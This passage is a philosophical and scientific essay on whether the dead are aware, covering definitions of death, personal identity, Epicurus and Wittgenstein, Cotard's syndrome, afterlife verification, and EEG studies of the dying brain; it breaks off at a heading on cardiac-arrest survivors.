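# Are the dead aware? Death, the permanent loss of experience, and the continuity of consciousness

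## What the question asks: dying, being dead, and losing consciousness for good

Whether the dead are aware of anything is among the oldest questions in philosophy. If they have no experience at all, it is unclear how death can be bad for them, or what exactly people fear when they fear it. Some writers have gone further and argued that consciousness in some sense never stops, since nobody ever experiences the absence of experience. To make sense of any of this, we first need to distinguish the several things people mean by "death".

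### Dying and being dead

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), the molecules of a living thing can work together to take in new matter and shed old matter, so that the thing keeps its form while its ingredients change. Being alive is having this capacity. *Dying* is the process or event of losing it, gradually or all at once, and *being dead* is having lost it. "Socrates is dead" means roughly that he died at some earlier time. It is true today, although not even his corpse remains, because it does not require that he now be anywhere, in any condition.

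Philosophers disagree about whether there is a moment of death that separates dying from being dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, some compare the change to dusk, with no instant at which day becomes night. Others hold that an organism as a whole dies at a definite moment, even if doctors can identify that moment only afterwards. Doctors have to pick a point either way. *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), which the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges issued and British doctors follow, defines death as the permanent loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe.

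A person can certainly experience dying. It may be painful or frightening, or it may pass unnoticed, as when someone dies asleep. It is harder to say whether a person can experience the moment of death. A dying person could have experiences right up to that moment, but if the capacity for consciousness ends then, the person experiences nothing afterward and so cannot feel the moment as a border between two conditions. The question "are the dead aware?" is about being dead, which is the difficult case.

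### Experience and its subject

The usual definition of experience comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who proposed in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, something it is like *for* the organism. No human can know from the inside what it is like to navigate by echoes, as bats do, but most people accept that it is like something for a bat. There is nothing it is like to be a table or a tree, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The *subject* of an experience is whoever or whatever has it.

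This standard is deliberately low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists more demanding senses of "conscious", such as being awake and alert, or being self-conscious in the sense of being aware that one is aware. Many animals and young children might fail a strict test of self-consciousness, and a dreamer can have vivid experience without being awake. If the dead had even a dim sensation of warmth, with no idea who or where they were, there would be something it is like to be dead, and the answer to the question would be yes.

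Having the capacity for consciousness is also different from using it. In their encyclopedia entry *Consciousness*, Sergent and de Vignemont (2026) distinguish whether something can be conscious at all from the state it is in at a given time. A patient under a general anaesthetic may have no experience for an hour but, unlike a table, is still the sort of thing that has experiences.

"Are the dead aware?" can mean either "Are they aware of anything?" or "Are they aware of being dead?" Being aware of being dead requires being aware of something, so if the dead have no experience, the answer to both questions is no.

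Knowing in advance that one will be dead is different from both kinds of awareness. A patient who goes into surgery at nine o'clock knows that she will be unconscious by ten. At ten, if the anaesthetic has worked, she is not aware of being unconscious or of anything else. At noon she works out from the clock and the bandage what must have happened. Living people's knowledge that they will be dead is like the patient's knowledge at nine. It is real knowledge about a future condition, but it gives them no experience of being in that condition.

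### Whether the dead still exist

One possible reason the dead have no experience is that they no longer exist. The philosopher Fred Feldman named this claim the *termination thesis* in order to argue against it. Francescotti (2017), in *Surviving death*, quotes his definition of it as the view that "people go out of existence when they die". Someone could stop being a *person* at death, as a child eventually stops being a child, and still exist as something else. The termination thesis rules this out, since it implies that the individual no longer exists as anything at all. Many philosophers accept the thesis, and Francescotti traces versions of it to Aristotle and Locke.

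Feldman takes the opposing view that people often go on existing for a while as corpses. Ordinary talk seems to support him, though he concedes that this evidence is weak. We are inclined to say that the frog on the dissecting table once ate flies, and after a roof collapses, rescuers speak of dead people in the house. But we can always rephrase such statements. We can say instead that the thing on the table is the dead body of the frog that ate the flies.

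Francescotti thinks imagined cases of restored life make a better argument. In one, taken from the philosopher Steven Luper, a man dies of a heart attack and begins to decompose before his nephew puts the corpse in a freezer. Centuries later, scientists thaw it and use a machine to move every atom back to where it was before the attack. The result is a living man, who seems to be the same human animal that died. Francescotti argues from such possibilities that in many actual cases, where no one restores the body, the animal also exists after death. A defender of the termination thesis can reply that the man went out of existence and later came back into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death likewise allows that someone whom a machine had reduced to stored atoms and then rebuilt would not exist during the storage, even if he existed again afterwards. The reply sounds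 more strained when a nearly intact body has been in the freezer all along.

We can leave this dispute open, though, when asking whether the dead are aware. If the termination thesis is true, nobody is left to have an experience. If it is false, the person still exists, but as a corpse. Things can exist without having experiences, as tables do, and Francescotti assumes, like nearly everyone else, that corpses have no mental life.

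*Are there dead persons?* argues that the dead remain persons. It draws on Marya Schechtman's theory, on which persons are the units of our practical and ethical judgment, and counts this conclusion in the theory's favour because people do treat the dead as having moral claims. The dead may have such claims, but it would not follow that they experience anything.

### What kind of thing comes to an end

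When a person ends depends on what a person is, and philosophers give three main accounts of that. *Animalists* hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. According to what the encyclopedia calls *mindism*, each of us is a mind, which may or may not be capable of self-awareness, and lasts as long as that mind does. *Personists* hold that we are beings with the capacity for self-awareness, and they usually add that our survival depends on psychological features such as memory and character and on how these connect over time.

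In an ordinary death all of this ends within minutes or hours, and the accounts hardly differ. They can differ more after illness or injury. A woman with severe dementia may no longer know who she is, though she still flinches at pain and settles when someone sings to her. The animal is alive and so is the mind, since she has experiences. A personist may have to say that the woman her family knew no longer exists.

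A man can lose the function of his cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, while his brainstem still works. He breathes unaided and his eyes open and close, because the brainstem drives breathing and the cycle of sleep and waking. Doctors have called this condition the persistent vegetative state. If he has lost all capacity for experience, then mindists and personists hold that he no longer exists, while animalists hold that he still does. Olson, a leading animalist, accepts that the mental capacities of such patients "are permanently destroyed" and grants that we might not want to call them people, but he insists that they are still living human animals.

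The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that death need not have a single date, because the subject of consciousness and the organism can die at different times. The subject dies when the capacity for consciousness is irreversibly lost, and the organism dies when its parts irreversibly stop working together. On this view, in a genuine vegetative state the subject has died but the organism is still alive.

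The word "genuine" matters because researchers have found awareness in some patients who seem to have none, and no validated test can establish that the capacity for consciousness is gone while the brainstem works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defining death.

These cases show that the person and experience need not end at the same time. On the personist view, experience can continue in a body after the person has gone, while on the animalist view, the person can outlast all experience by years. A surgeon might also keep a brain alive and conscious after the rest of the body has died, though for human beings this is still hypothetical. If a bare brain is not an animal, the animalist has to accept that the animal has died while experience continues, and say whose experience it is. Only on the mindist view do the two end together by definition. It is therefore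 safer to ask when the capacity for experience ends, and to ask separately whose ending that was.

### Sleep, suspension and loss for good

Experience can also stop without anyone dying. Most people suppose that a person in *dreamless sleep* has no experience, but the brain remains able to produce experience again. What makes the person who wakes the same one who fell asleep is a separate question.

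In a *suspended life*, the bodily processes stop as well. Fertility clinics soak human embryos in a protective fluid and keep them in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, and a thawed embryo can grow into a child. An embryo that young presumably has no experience to interrupt, so Feldman's imagined adult is a more useful example here. A man with a fatal disease lets a company inject him with a similar fluid and freeze him solid. Ten years later a cure exists, the company thaws him, doctors treat him, and he goes on with his life.

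Was he dead in the meantime? The encyclopedia's entry on death counts the frozen embryo as alive because it can still resume its activities. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, finds it more natural to call a frozen person neither alive nor dead. They agree on what happens in the freezer but differ over the label, and under either label the man had no experience for ten years.

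Loss "for good" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Bernat (2010), in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination*, calls a loss permanent if it *will not* reverse and irreversible if it *cannot*. Suppose a patient's heart has stopped in a hospital with a bypass machine that could restore circulation, but the doctors follow the patient's instruction not to resuscitate. The loss is permanent because nobody will reverse it, but for at least some minutes it is not irreversible, because somebody could. Once the body has been cremated, the loss is also irreversible.

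The British colleges replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" in their 2025 code because, they said, "permanent" is clearer and fits what doctors confirm at most deaths. Critics object that someone whom doctors could still resuscitate is not yet dead. That objection is serious when deciding when surgeons may remove organs. It matters less for awareness, because a patient who loses consciousness and never regains it has no further experience, even if doctors could have revived them.

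The frozen man shows how much the two ideas can differ. Suppose the power fails in the ninth year and his body thaws and rots. For nine years the company could have revived him, but his loss of experience was permanent from the day they froze him, because nobody ever reversed it. Those nine years were no different for him than if he had later been revived, since he had no experience during them in either case.

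Someone who falls into dreamless sleep and dies before morning, as often happens, has their last experience hours before death, while they are still capable of having more.

### Brains and souls

All of this assumes that experience depends on a living brain. Most of the philosophers in these debates share that assumption, but a great many people reject it. Plato thought death was the separation of the soul from the body. According to *Personal Identity and the Afterlife*, the ancient Greeks held that a non-physical soul survives by itself, while most Christian churches believe that the soul continues but that the person is complete only when God has raised the body and reunited the two. Still, as McMahan observes in *Brain death, cortical death and persistent vegetative state*, most people agree that the dead have at least ceased to be *here*.

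One argument for the assumption starts from small injuries. In *Life After Death and the Devastation of the Grave*, Olson (2015) reasons that if people could stay conscious through the total destruction of their bodies, they could surely stay conscious through relatively minor and temporary damage (quoted in a blog post by Wardell, 2015, a critic of Olson). Yet a blow to the head can knock someone out. This counts against the idea that souls think perfectly well on their own, but it has much less force against a believer who expects God to intervene. In an essay from Biola University, a Christian institution in California, one writer distinguishes soul from body and expects to exist after death without a body, but denies that souls can think without brains unless by a miracle. Someone who holds this view would expect people to faint, and fainting leaves open what happens after death.

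The question changes for people who believe that the soul survives death. If the soul is awake after death, the dead have experiences, and the remaining questions are what those experiences are like and whether whoever has them is still the person who died. If the soul exists but cannot think until God restores the body, the dead are more like the man in the freezer, because they have no experience for now but the loss is not permanent.

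If experience needs a living brain, three questions remain. Can anyone experience being dead? If nobody can, does the absence of experience matter to the person who loses it? Most people's fear of death suggests that it does, but the Greek philosopher Epicurus denied it. And when one person's experience has ended, does experience continue for anyone in a way that should matter to the person about to die?

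## Whether anyone can be aware of being dead

The best-known argument that nobody can experience being dead is about 2,300 years old. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, described death as the loss of all awareness. He wrote that "when we are, death is not come", and that once death has come, we no longer exist. A person and that person's death are therefore never there at the same time. Epicurus concluded that death is not bad for us, but to get that far he also needed a theory of what makes things good or bad. A conclusion about awareness alone takes fewer assumptions:

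1. A person is aware of something at a given time only if that person is capable of experience at that time.
2. Nobody who is dead is capable of experience.
3. So nobody who is dead is aware of anything.
4. To be aware of being dead, a person must be dead and must be aware of something.
5. So nobody is ever aware of being dead.

Step 4 relies on a difference between awareness and belief. People can believe that it is raining when it isn't, but they cannot be aware that it is raining unless it is. In the same way, a living woman might believe that she is dead, but she could not be aware of being dead, because she is alive.

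Epicurus relied on the stronger claim that the dead do not exist. Bjarnason (2003), in *Epicurus' Second Remedy*, quotes the modern writer Preuss, who infers that the dead cannot be anything, even dead: "Quite literally there is no one who is dead." This inference assumes that being dead is a condition someone has to be in, but "Socrates is dead" can be true without anyone being in such a condition. The numbered argument avoids this problem because it is only about what the dead are capable of and leaves open whether they exist.

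### Testing the premises

It is hard to deny that awareness requires someone capable of experience. Some philosophers think there is no self beyond a stream of experiences. Even if they are right, an experience that belonged to nobody would not be a dead person's awareness.

Suppose a woman dies on Monday, and on Friday a machine like the one in Luper's example brings her back to life by putting her atoms back in place. On Friday she can truthfully say, "I was dead on Wednesday," but she was aware of nothing on Wednesday. She knows she was dead only in the way that a surgical patient works out at noon that she was unconscious at ten.

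Whether the dead are incapable of experience depends partly on what "dead" means. The British medical code includes the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness in its definition of death, so premise 2 is true by definition under the code. This doesn't settle whether anyone survives, because a believer in souls can reply that nobody ever dies in this sense. To leave the question open, we should define death as the loss of biological life and ask whether experience ever continues after it.

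Someone who thinks that people continue to exist as corpses can accept premise 2, since hardly anyone thinks that corpses have experiences. On this view, Epicurus was wrong that the dead no longer exist. Preuss was wrong too, since someone who is dead is lying in the morgue, but the numbered argument still works.

A believer in a soul that stays awake after the body dies has to reject premise 2. Epicurus had a reply based on his physics, which Bjarnason sets out from another of Epicurus's letters. He thought the soul was material, made of very fine particles something like breath mixed with heat, and that it could perceive only because the rest of the body enclosed it. When the body breaks up, the particles scatter and the power of perception is lost. He also argued that the soul could not be immaterial, because the only immaterial thing is empty space, which cannot act or be acted upon,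 and the soul does both.

Few people now accept Epicurus's physics, and anyone who believes in an immaterial soul will deny that empty space is the only immaterial thing. But his more general idea, that perception depends on a working body, could be true even if his theory of particles is false, and there is far better evidence for it today than he had.

If the believer is right, though, and Maria's body dies on Monday, her soul is awake on Tuesday and remembers the death. She is then aware that her biological life is over, and in that sense aware of being dead, so the numbered argument fails in her case. But she is not aware of what Epicurus meant by death, the absence of all awareness. Nobody could be aware of that, whatever souls are, because a person who is aware of anything still has awareness.

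Some religious views don't require a soul that stays awake after death. In *Theology and Verification*, the philosopher of religion John Hick (1960) described one that he found in the letters of Paul. As Hick understood it, a person who has died is extinct unless God acts, and God may then re-create that person with a new kind of body. Between the death and the re-creation, there is nobody to be aware of anything. The re-created person remembers having died but is alive again, much like the woman on Friday.

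### Wittgenstein on death and life

In the translation the Wittgenstein Project has put online, remark 6.4311 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* begins, "Death is not an event of life. Death is not lived through." The remark just before it reads, "As in death, too, the world does not change, but ceases."

In the second remark, the world that ceases is the world as it is for one person, since other people and things still exist after someone dies. Arnswald (2026), in *Death is not an event in life. Death is not lived through*, points out that elsewhere in the book Wittgenstein equates the world with life and treats the subject as a limit of the world, not something inside it. Wittgenstein's notebook for July 1916 has the same sentence about death and adds that death is not a fact of the world. Since other people's deaths do happen in the world, Arnswald takes him to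 mean one's own death as one might experience it.

Wittgenstein wrote that life is endless "in the way that our visual field is without limit". The Wittgenstein Initiative's memorial notice for a scholar, *Marjorie Perloff 1931-2024*, quotes the full remark in German and English. We see things less clearly at the sides of our vision, and we cannot see behind our heads, but we never see an edge with a blank beyond it. Similarly, a person has a last experience but no later experience that would mark it as the last.

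People can still experience dying. A woman dying of heart failure may notice for days that she is short of breath, know why, and say goodbye to her children. Wittgenstein's remark is true of being dead, and of the instant of death if there is one, but not of the days before.

Arnswald draws a stronger conclusion than the remark supports. According to the *Tractatus*, to understand a proposition is to know what is the case if it is true. Arnswald argues that since nobody knows what experiencing their own death would be, it is pointless to talk about it literally. That may be right about the sentence "I will experience being dead". But "I will be dead in 2150" is clear, and anyone alive in 2150 will be able to check it. People make wills and buy life insurance because they understand sentences like that.

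### The thought "I am dead"

A man records a video for his family that begins, "If you are watching this, I am dead," and by the time they watch it, he has died. "I am dead" is therefore not a contradiction, since what it describes can happen. The difficulty is in thinking it while it is true.

"I do not exist" is not a contradiction, if a contradiction is something that could not be true under any circumstances. Nobody now living existed in 1700. But nobody can think "I do not exist" and be right, because someone has to exist to think it. Descartes relied on this when he argued that he could not doubt his own existence, and no discovery about souls or brains could change it.

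"I am dead" is different, because whether it is always false when someone thinks it depends on whether the dead think. If they do, Maria's soul could think "I am dead" on Tuesday and be right. So someone who argues that the dead have no thoughts because no one can think "I am dead" and be right has assumed what they set out to prove.

"I am asleep" can be true when someone thinks it, since people sometimes realise in the middle of a dream that they are dreaming. Sleep does not rule out experience. "I am having no experience" does rule it out, so anyone who consciously thinks it is wrong. If death is the end of all experience, being dead is like dreamless sleep in this respect, and the idea of lying in the dark and noticing that one is dead really is contradictory. (Freud thought that nobody can imagine their own death at all, which is a further claim.)

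### Living people who believe they are dead

Some people sincerely believe that they are dead. They have *Cotard's syndrome*, a rare condition named after the French psychiatrist Jules Cotard. According to *Cotard's Syndrome in a Patient with Schizophrenia*, he lectured in Paris in June 1880 about a 43-year-old woman who believed that she had no brain, nerves, stomach or soul. She concluded that she did not need to eat and would exist forever unless someone burned her.

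*A vessel without a pilot* (Gerrans, 2022) retells a case that the patient's doctors published in 2013. Eight months after a suicide attempt, a 48-year-old man told his general practitioner that his brain had died. "I am coming to prove that I am dead", he said. He said that he no longer needed food or sleep, and that he was stuck in a half-life because his brain was dead but his body was alive. He accepted that his ability to see, hear, think, remember and talk proved his mind was alive. He could not explain how his mind could be alive without a living brain, but he remained certain that his brain was dead.

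He was not aware of being dead, because he was alive. He was having experiences throughout and had a false belief about them. He was unusual in how much of the problem he saw. He had noticed the evidence that his mind was working, but he kept his belief by rejecting the ordinary connection between minds and brains.

Other patients go further and deny that they exist, as 69% did in a survey of one hundred published cases cited in Billon's *Making Sense of the Cotard Syndrome*. One told a doctor, "I am not anything anymore. I do not exist." Billon treats being dead and not existing as separate delusions, partly because some patients think they are in an afterlife. Young (2013), in *The Cotard delusion*, writes that to declare oneself dead or non-existent is self-evidently a contradiction. But only the claim not to exist is refuted by being made. Someone who believes in an afterlife can say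 he has died without contradicting himself, even if he is wrong.

It is surprising that anyone can believe a thought that defeats itself so quickly. Billon argues that Cotard patients are describing real and very strange experiences. He compares them with people who have *depersonalisation*, a more common condition in which people's thoughts and feelings seem not to be their own. Gerrans quotes one person with the condition who said it was almost as if "I have died, but no one has thought to tell me". People with depersonalisation know that this is only how it feels. Billon thinks Cotard patients have similar experiences but take them at face value.

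Gerrans disagrees about the cause. He thinks that in Cotard's syndrome the brain can no longer regulate basic functions such as sleep, appetite and arousal, and that the patient's whole sense of being a self breaks down as a result. On either account the patient is having an experience, often a terrible one. At most, we can learn from these cases what it is like to *feel* dead, and only a living person can feel that way.

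Young raises the possibility that these patients mean something else by "dead", such as emotional or spiritual death. If so, what they say may sometimes be true, but it is not about being dead in the sense that matters here. Some of them clearly do mean physical death. Flach, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, describe a man of 88 who insisted that he was in the morgue and would soon go to the crematorium, and also that his bones had already been cremated. He was severely depressed and had *delirium*, a fluctuating state of confusion, after a suicide attempt, which complicates the case. But he held the belief in his clearer periods too. It faded with treatment, and two months later he had no sign of it.

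People can also make this mistake without any delusion. *Exploring the Experience of Patients Who Received Mechanical Ventilation Support* describes several intensive-care patients who could not tell whether they were alive. One arrived at the hospital, heard people crying hysterically, and thought they were at their own funeral in a funeral home. The inference was understandable given what the patient could hear and how ill they were, but it was wrong, and hearing anything at all was a good reason to doubt it.

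### Knowing that one will die

The living can still be aware that they are going to die. Schumacher's *Death and Mortality in Contemporary Philosophy* quotes Pascal, who wrote, "All I know is that I must soon die", and added that death itself was what he knew least. But knowing that everyone dies seems to differ from realising that one will die oneself. Schumacher gives the example of Tolstoy's character Ivan Ilyich, who learned from a logic book as a boy that Caius is a man, men are mortal, and so Caius is mortal. He never doubted that the argument applied to Caius, but when he falls fatally ill he finds that he cannot apply it to himself.

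The German philosopher Martin Heidegger emphasized this difference in *Being and Time* (1927). According to Schumacher, he thought that in everyday life we rely on the idea that "one dies", which makes death something that happens to people in general, later, and so no threat to anyone in particular. To face death properly, for Heidegger, is to live with it as a possibility that is always one's own, that could come at any time and that nobody else can take over. A man may know that he and his brother are both mortal and still put off seeing him year after year, but he would probably visit if he took in that this year might be his last.

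Heidegger later wrote that mortals are those who "can experience death as death", and that animals cannot. He is describing living people's awareness of an end still ahead of them, so his claim does not contradict Epicurus's argument, although it seems to out of context. This awareness resembles the surgical patient's knowledge at nine o'clock, though it may change how someone lives in a way that hers does not. Schumacher also reports Heidegger's opinion that animals merely perish because they lack consciousness and language. But if there is something it is like to be a bat, at least some animals are conscious, and what they lack is more likely an idea of death.

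Some philosophers think we can get closer than this through the death of someone we love. *Your death* starts from Epicurus's claim that we and our deaths never exist at the same time, and proposes that when a close friend dies, "I can partly experience my own death." There is some truth in this. When a woman's husband of fifty years dies, part of her own life ends too, since nobody else remembers their first flat or gets the old jokes. She may understand for the first time that a person can be gone completely, and that it will happen to her.

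The strength of that claim depends on what "partly" means. The widow experiences an absence when she lays one plate instead of two and notices that the house is quiet. If her husband has no experience, nothing is quiet for him and he does not miss her. She learns what his being dead is like for her, and perhaps what her own death will be like for her children, but his death gives her no experience, even partial, of what being dead is like for him.

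### What a survivor could find out

If people do survive death, though, they might be able to know it. Hick, who was interested in whether religious claims can be tested, argued that the belief that we go on having experiences after bodily death includes a prediction that each of us will remember having died. A person who has died will find out if the prediction is true, but nobody will ever find out from experience that it is false.

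The philosopher Moritz Schlick, whom Hick quotes, described how to test whether there is an afterlife: "Wait until you die!" Suppose two sisters disagree about whether there is one. If the believer is right, they may one day find out, but neither will ever know it if the sceptic is right.

Hick compared the situation to looking for three sevens in a row among the digits of pi. Finding them proves that they are there, but failing to find them never proves that they aren't, because the digits go on forever. (Such a run does occur within the first two thousand digits.) Death is different because, if it ends experience, nobody is left to do the searching. Hick's other example is closer. A geologist correctly predicts that ice will cover the earth in fifteen million years, but by then the human race has died out and nobody can confirm it.

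Nielsen, in *Eschatological Verification*, a reply to Hick, was troubled by the idea that something could be verified but not falsified, though he did not pursue it. The idea need not be so strange, since "I will wake up tomorrow" is like this for the person who says it. If she wakes, she will know it was true, but if she dies in the night, she will never learn it was false. Other people can find her in the morning, but they have no comparable way to check on a soul.

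Nielsen also doubted that talk of a "resurrection world" in a different space means anything. That is a more serious objection to Hick's version of survival, because we have to understand a prediction before we can say what would confirm it.

*Eschatological Falsification* (2008) argues that on Hick's own assumptions the existence of the Christian God could be disproved as well as proved. That may be right, but it does not affect what Hick said about survival. Even if people in an afterlife could discover that the Christian God did not exist, they could not discover that they had failed to survive.

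Confirming survival would also take more than having another experience. Hick defined verification as removing the grounds for rational doubt. The intensive-care patient who heard crying and the man who came to prove that he was dead were both awake when they wrongly believed that they had died. A woman who wakes up after what she took to be her death should first suspect that she did not die. She would need further evidence, such as clear signs that she was no longer in her old body or anywhere on earth.

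This asymmetry does not favour survival, even though nobody has ever discovered that death is the end. Nobody could have discovered it, because it would be false if people survive death, and otherwise the dead could not discover anything. The observation that no dead person has found death to be the end therefore has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so by the ordinary rules of probability it should not change our confidence in either. Someone who gave survival a one in ten chance before noticing it should give it the same chance afterwards.

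The asymmetry does not count against survival either. Sceptics cannot fairly complain that believers have not said what would confirm their view, since Hick has, and believers cannot ask sceptics for someone who has experienced extinction, because extinction would leave no such person. Both sides therefore have to argue from evidence that the living can collect. *The Philosophy of Religion II* (2008) reports that Bertrand Russell and Antony Flew thought the evidence for the mind's dependence on the body so strong that survival was highly improbable, and that Christian philosophers including Peter Geach, Richard Swinburne and Hick himself rejected their view. If Russell and Flew were right about the evidence, believers have more to explain. Some of the most direct evidence comes from people whose brains are shutting down.

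## What happens to experience as the brain dies

When a person's heart stops, blood no longer carries oxygen to the brain, and the person passes out within seconds. Doctors can then follow the brain's activity on an *electroencephalogram* (EEG), which records the electrical rhythms that large groups of nerve cells produce together. Greyson, Kelly and Dunseath (2013), in *Surge of neurophysiological activity in the dying brain*, cite recordings from patients in which these rhythms began to slow and weaken an average of 6.5 seconds after the heart stopped. The EEG was flat within 10 to 20 seconds.

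A brain with a flat EEG is not yet dead. Its nerve cells have stopped signalling, but each still keeps an electrical charge across its outer membrane, which it needs in order to signal again. Charged particles constantly leak through the membrane, and the cell spends energy pumping them back. Without oxygen, the energy runs out after a few minutes and the cell loses its charge. The loss spreads through the brain's grey matter as a slow wave, called *terminal spreading depolarisation* when the brain never recovers from it.

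Dreier, Major and colleagues (2018), in *Terminal Spreading Depolarization and Electrical Silence in Death of Human Cerebral Cortex*, recorded this wave in dying patients. They studied nine people with devastating brain injuries who already had electrodes on or inside their brains when doctors withdrew life support. In eight, activity stopped at all the electrodes at about the same time as oxygen ran low. In the ninth, a barbiturate had stopped it hours earlier. The wave typically began about four minutes after the final drop in blood flow, and between 13 and 266 seconds after brain activity stopped.

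Dreier called the wave "tsunami-like" in COSBID's *Terminal spreading depolarization and electrical silence in brain death*, a web page from his research group. The wave is unlikely to bring a last burst of experience, because cells that have lost their charge cannot signal. It also usually arrives when the EEG is already flat, according to *Between life and death*, a review of the dying brain. By then the patient has probably been unconscious for minutes. People with migraine can be awake during a similar wave, but theirs is brief and harmless, according to *Spreading depolarization*, and the rest of the brain is working normally.

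Even this wave is reversible at first, because the cells recharge and survive if blood flow returns soon enough. Dreier and colleagues call the point at which the cells start to die the *commitment point*. It comes from a few minutes to more than ten minutes after the wave begins, depending on temperature, remaining blood flow and cell type. Doctors have no test that can show a patient has passed it.

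Some cells can start working again much later than this. In 2019, Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University reported pumping a blood substitute through the brains of pigs four hours after slaughter. Blood vessels responded to drugs, cells used sugar and oxygen again, and some nerve cells could still fire. The team saw none of the organised activity across the whole brain that accompanies consciousness, but the fluid contained drugs that suppress nerve signalling, so the experiment could not show whether that activity would have returned without them. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, which considers using the method on terminally ill volunteers, warns that their revived brains might go through long or repeated near-death experiences. Nobody knows whether that could happen. If it did, the volunteers' loss of experience would not have been permanent, but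 experience would have returned only after their brains had started working again.

### Three ways of declaring death

Doctors cannot observe the end of experience directly, so they use other signs to decide when someone has died. Under the circulatory criterion, a person is dead when heartbeat and breathing have stopped for good. Before removing organs, doctors wait 2 to 10 minutes after circulation stops, depending on local rules. Under the whole-brain criterion, which American states accept as an alternative, a person is dead when the entire brain has irreversibly stopped functioning, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. British doctors look only for permanent loss of brainstem function, which meets the British definition of death because breathing and wakefulness both depend on the brainstem.

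Experience can end before or after the heart stops. Chest compressions push a little blood to the brain, sometimes enough to restore consciousness while the heart is still stopped. According to *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation*, such patients may open their eyes, groan or fight the rescuers, and these signs disappear when the compressions pause. In one of Dreier's nine patients, a 29-year-old man with a gunshot wound, the pressure inside the skull rose so high that his brain became electrically silent and the terminal wave began while he was still alive by the circulatory criterion, more than three hours before his circulation stopped.

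The whole-brain criterion requires more than the end of experience. A patient in a genuine vegetative state may never have another experience, but she is not dead by this criterion because her brainstem still works. Some patients who meet the usual tests for whole-brain death still release hormones from a small region deep in the brain. This is a problem for a criterion that requires the entire brain to have stopped working, but it is hardly a sign of awareness.

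The British criterion has the opposite difficulty. A bleed confined to the brainstem can destroy it while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, still has a blood supply and some electrical activity. Defenders of the criterion reply that the cortex cannot support consciousness without the part of the brainstem that keeps people awake. They are probably right, because smaller injuries to that part cause comas. But this is an inference from other patients, because someone whose brainstem has been destroyed cannot report an experience.

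### Surges of activity in dying brains

Jimo Borjigin, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, disagreed with the many scientists who had assumed that the brain does little once the heart stops. She told the journalist Ed Yong that "death is a process" (Yong (2013), in *In Dying Brains, Signs of Heightened Consciousness*). Her team published its evidence in *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain* (2013). The researchers fixed electrodes to the skulls of nine rats, recorded their brain activity while they were awake and under anaesthetic, and then stopped their hearts with an injection of potassium chloride.

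About ten seconds after the heart stopped, the rats' brains began to produce strong *gamma* activity, a fast rhythm, here mostly at around 40 cycles a second. This lasted up to 20 seconds before the EEG went flat. Gamma activity in distant parts of the brain was more closely synchronised than when the rats were awake. Since many scientists link gamma to perception, attention and memory, Borjigin's team took the surge as a sign of heightened conscious processing. They suggested that something similar might explain *near-death experiences*, the vivid episodes some people report after coming close to death, often with a feeling of peace, a bright light or a view of their own body from outside.

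Greyson and his colleagues were not convinced, because nobody can establish what the rats experienced, if anything. The surge was also a tiny fraction of the electrical power in the brain just before the arrest, and every rat had one, while only 10 to 20% of people who survive a cardiac arrest report a near-death experience. According to Shaw (2024), in *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, Borjigin's team replied that gamma activity, not total power, is what matters for consciousness, and that patients vary much more than laboratory rats do. They added that many patients may have had the experience and forgotten it. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a patient who remembers nothing is then not evidence for or against it.

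Shaw found a more damaging problem in the team's own results. The absolute power of gamma hardly differed between awake and anaesthetised rats. If so, a large amount of gamma is poor evidence that a rat is conscious. Gamma did make up a larger share of total activity in the awake rats, at least at its higher frequencies, so it still has some link to consciousness. *Near-Death High-Frequency Hyper-Synchronization in the Rat Hippocampus* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) then reported a surge in anaesthetised rats dying of a sedative overdose. Rats are unlikely to have experiences in that condition, so a surge can probably occur without any.

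Researchers have also seen surges in people. Shaw describes a 2009 study of seven terminally ill patients. Just after the patients lost their blood pressure, their monitors showed a spike of activity that typically lasted 30 to 80 seconds. Most of the monitors gave only a single number meant to track depth of anaesthesia, so it is unclear what the spikes consisted of.

*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (Vicente, Rizzuto and colleagues, 2022) reports a full EEG, but from only one patient. He was 87, had bled around his brain after a fall, and was being monitored for seizures when his heart stopped. News reports that his brain might have replayed his life came from a remark in the paper that it was "intriguing to speculate" about a last recall. The power of his faster gamma rhythms did rise, from 0.04 to 0.20 microvolts squared, but in the half-minute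 before the arrest. Afterwards it was 0.02, lower than at any earlier stage. Gamma's share of his remaining brain activity was higher than it had been some minutes before the arrest, but only because the slower rhythms had faded even more. He had also had at least twelve seizures and was taking drugs to control them, and either could have affected the result.

The best human evidence so far comes from Borjigin's group. In *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023) re-examined recordings of four comatose patients who had died after doctors took them off ventilators. In two of them, both women, gamma power rose within seconds and reached between 2 and 391 times its earlier level, depending on the part of the brain. Gamma activity also became more synchronised in a region towards the back of the brain that is active when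 people dream and that some scientists consider the most important for consciousness. The other two patients had no such surge.

Both women had a history of seizures, which can produce similar rhythms. The researchers found no seizures on the EEG in the women's last hours but could not exclude small ones deep in the brain. Movement accounted for some of one woman's surge, and muscle activity for some of the other's. Xu and colleagues conclude that the activity suggests consciousness but does not demonstrate it, and may simply be part of the disease process. Neither woman survived, so no one could ask them whether they experienced anything.

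The surges also began before the women's hearts had stopped, and their heart rates rose at first. Even if both women were having vivid experiences, they had them while dying, before they met any of the three criteria for death.

### What survivors of cardiac arrest remember

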